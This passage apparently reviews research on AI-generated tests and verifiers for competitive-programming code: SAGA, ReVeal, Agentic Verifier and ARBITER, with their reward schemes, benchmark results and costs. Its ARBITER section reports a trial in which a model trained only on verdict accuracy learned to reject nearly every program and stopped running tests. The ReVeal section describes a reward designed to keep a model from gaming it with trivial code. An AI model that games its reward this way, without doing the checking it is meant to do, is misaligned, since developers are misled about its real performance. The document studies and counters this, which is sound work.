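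Ma and colleagues' own method, SAGA, also draws on correct and incorrect human submissions. Its tests caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, but they caught every known wrong submission for only 32.6% of problems. The problems had an average of about 37 known wrong submissions each. Both methods can improve benchmarks and training, but a model facing a new problem can't use them because it has no correct solution to generate the expected outputs.

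### ReVeal: training a model to write tests

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own tests, including the expected outputs. The model writes a program, then a set of tests, some taken from the problem statement and some new. A Python interpreter runs the program on these tests and returns the results to the model before it writes the next version. The loop ends when the program passes or the model runs out of turns.

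Training rewards each kind of turn separately. The reward for a turn that writes tests is the fraction of them that a known correct solution passes. The reward for a turn that revises the program is the improvement in its pass rate on the real tests, and the test-writing turn just before it shares that reward. Turns that write the program get no reward for valid tests, so the model can't raise its reward by writing trivial code that is easy to test. During training, the interpreter also runs only tests that agree with the correct solution. After training, the model has to rely on its own outputs without this filter.

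The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. On LiveCodeBench, the trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 36.9% of problems with its first program, 39.5% by the third turn and 42.4% by the nineteenth. It almost never broke a correct program when revising, whereas Self-RLEF with simulated outputs broke about one in twelve.

It is unclear how much of the 5.5-point gain came from the new tests, because the model could also run the examples from the problem statement, and Jin and colleagues do not report results for a version that could run only those. Rewarding the tests directly seems to have had little effect on the final score. In an experiment with a different starting model, it added 0.5 points over rewarding only the final program.

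### Choosing programs without knowing the right output

Another approach is to look for inputs on which two candidate programs disagree. If the problem has a single correct answer, at least one of the programs must then be wrong, so no expected output is needed. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind SAGA, trained a model called Agentic Verifier to find such inputs. It reads the problem and two programs, runs the programs in a sandbox, and writes a short generator for an input that should make their outputs differ.

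The verifier first learned from about 60,000 successful searches by a larger model. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it received a reward of +1 for a legal input that separated the programs, 0 for a legal input that did not, and −1 for an illegal or missing input.

The system runs all the candidates on the generated inputs. On each input, the programs that give the most common output each get a vote, and the system submits the program with the most votes. With 64 candidates per problem from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this solved 74.5% of a set of USACO problems. Voting on random inputs solved 70.2%, and choosing a program at random solved 62.8%.

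Unlike a public test, the vote fails if most candidates share a misreading, because the most common output is then wrong and a good test input counts against the correct programs.

The verifier also found a fault that a benchmark's tests had missed. The task was to remove pairs of neighboring numbers from a list to get the largest total difference. Two programs had passed all the tests, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96 one printed 159 and the other 167. The program that printed 167 did not require the numbers in a pair to be next to each other when removed.

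### ARBITER: judging one program at a time

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model, to judge each program on its own. ARBITER reads the problem and the code and can run its own tests in a sandbox, but it has no access to the private tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects the program for anything other than a compilation error, it also writes code that generates a counterexample, an input on which the program should fail.

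Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts did not work. Of the 20,000 training programs, 85% were wrong, so the model could get most of the reward by rejecting every program. In a trial with this reward, the average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

The final reward for rejecting a wrong program therefore depends mainly on evidence:

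| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correctly rejecting the program | 0.05 |
| Writing a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Producing a legal input | 0.10 |
| Breaking the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Naming the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Correctly accepting a program earns 1.00 without proof, because no single input can show that a program is correct. Finding a counterexample to a program that passed the official tests earns an extra 0.10. One such program contained a loop that took as many steps as the square of the number of identical entries. ARBITER made all 200,000 entries identical, so the loop needed 40 billion steps.

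Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on 900 programs, written by people and five language models, for 39 USACO problems from 2026. Training raised its accuracy at judging whether programs were correct from 71.4% to 87.4%. Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so rejecting every program would have scored about 67%, only slightly below the untrained model. Across these programs and a second set of faulty ones, the share of wrong programs for which ARBITER found a counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. It still rejected about a third of the correct programs for the harder USACO problems.

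These verdicts can also help choose among candidate programs. The table shows the share of problems solved when each method picks one of 64 programs written by the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Selection method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 28.9% |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | 71.4% | 31.3% |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.4% | 34.1% |
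| Vote on Agentic Verifier's inputs | 73.7% | 34.9% |
| ARBITER, one review per program | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| ARBITER, eight reviews per program | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| Perfect selection | 86.3% | 50.0% |

The comparison is not exact because Deng and colleagues generated new programs for the ARBITER rows, though a random choice from their programs scored about the same as in the earlier work. The methods also use different amounts of computation. An ARBITER review in the USACO tests averaged about 43,000 tokens, so reviewing each of 64 programs once would take about 2.8 million.

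In this experiment, ARBITER accepted 88.8% of the correct programs and only 3.6% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate for wrong programs is missing for simulation on public tests.

GPT-5.5, a stronger model, judged about 92% of the USACO programs correctly without special training or tools. It saw only the problem and the code, and used fewer than 10,000 tokens per program. At list prices, its output cost about $0.29 per program, compared with less than half a cent for ARBITER's.
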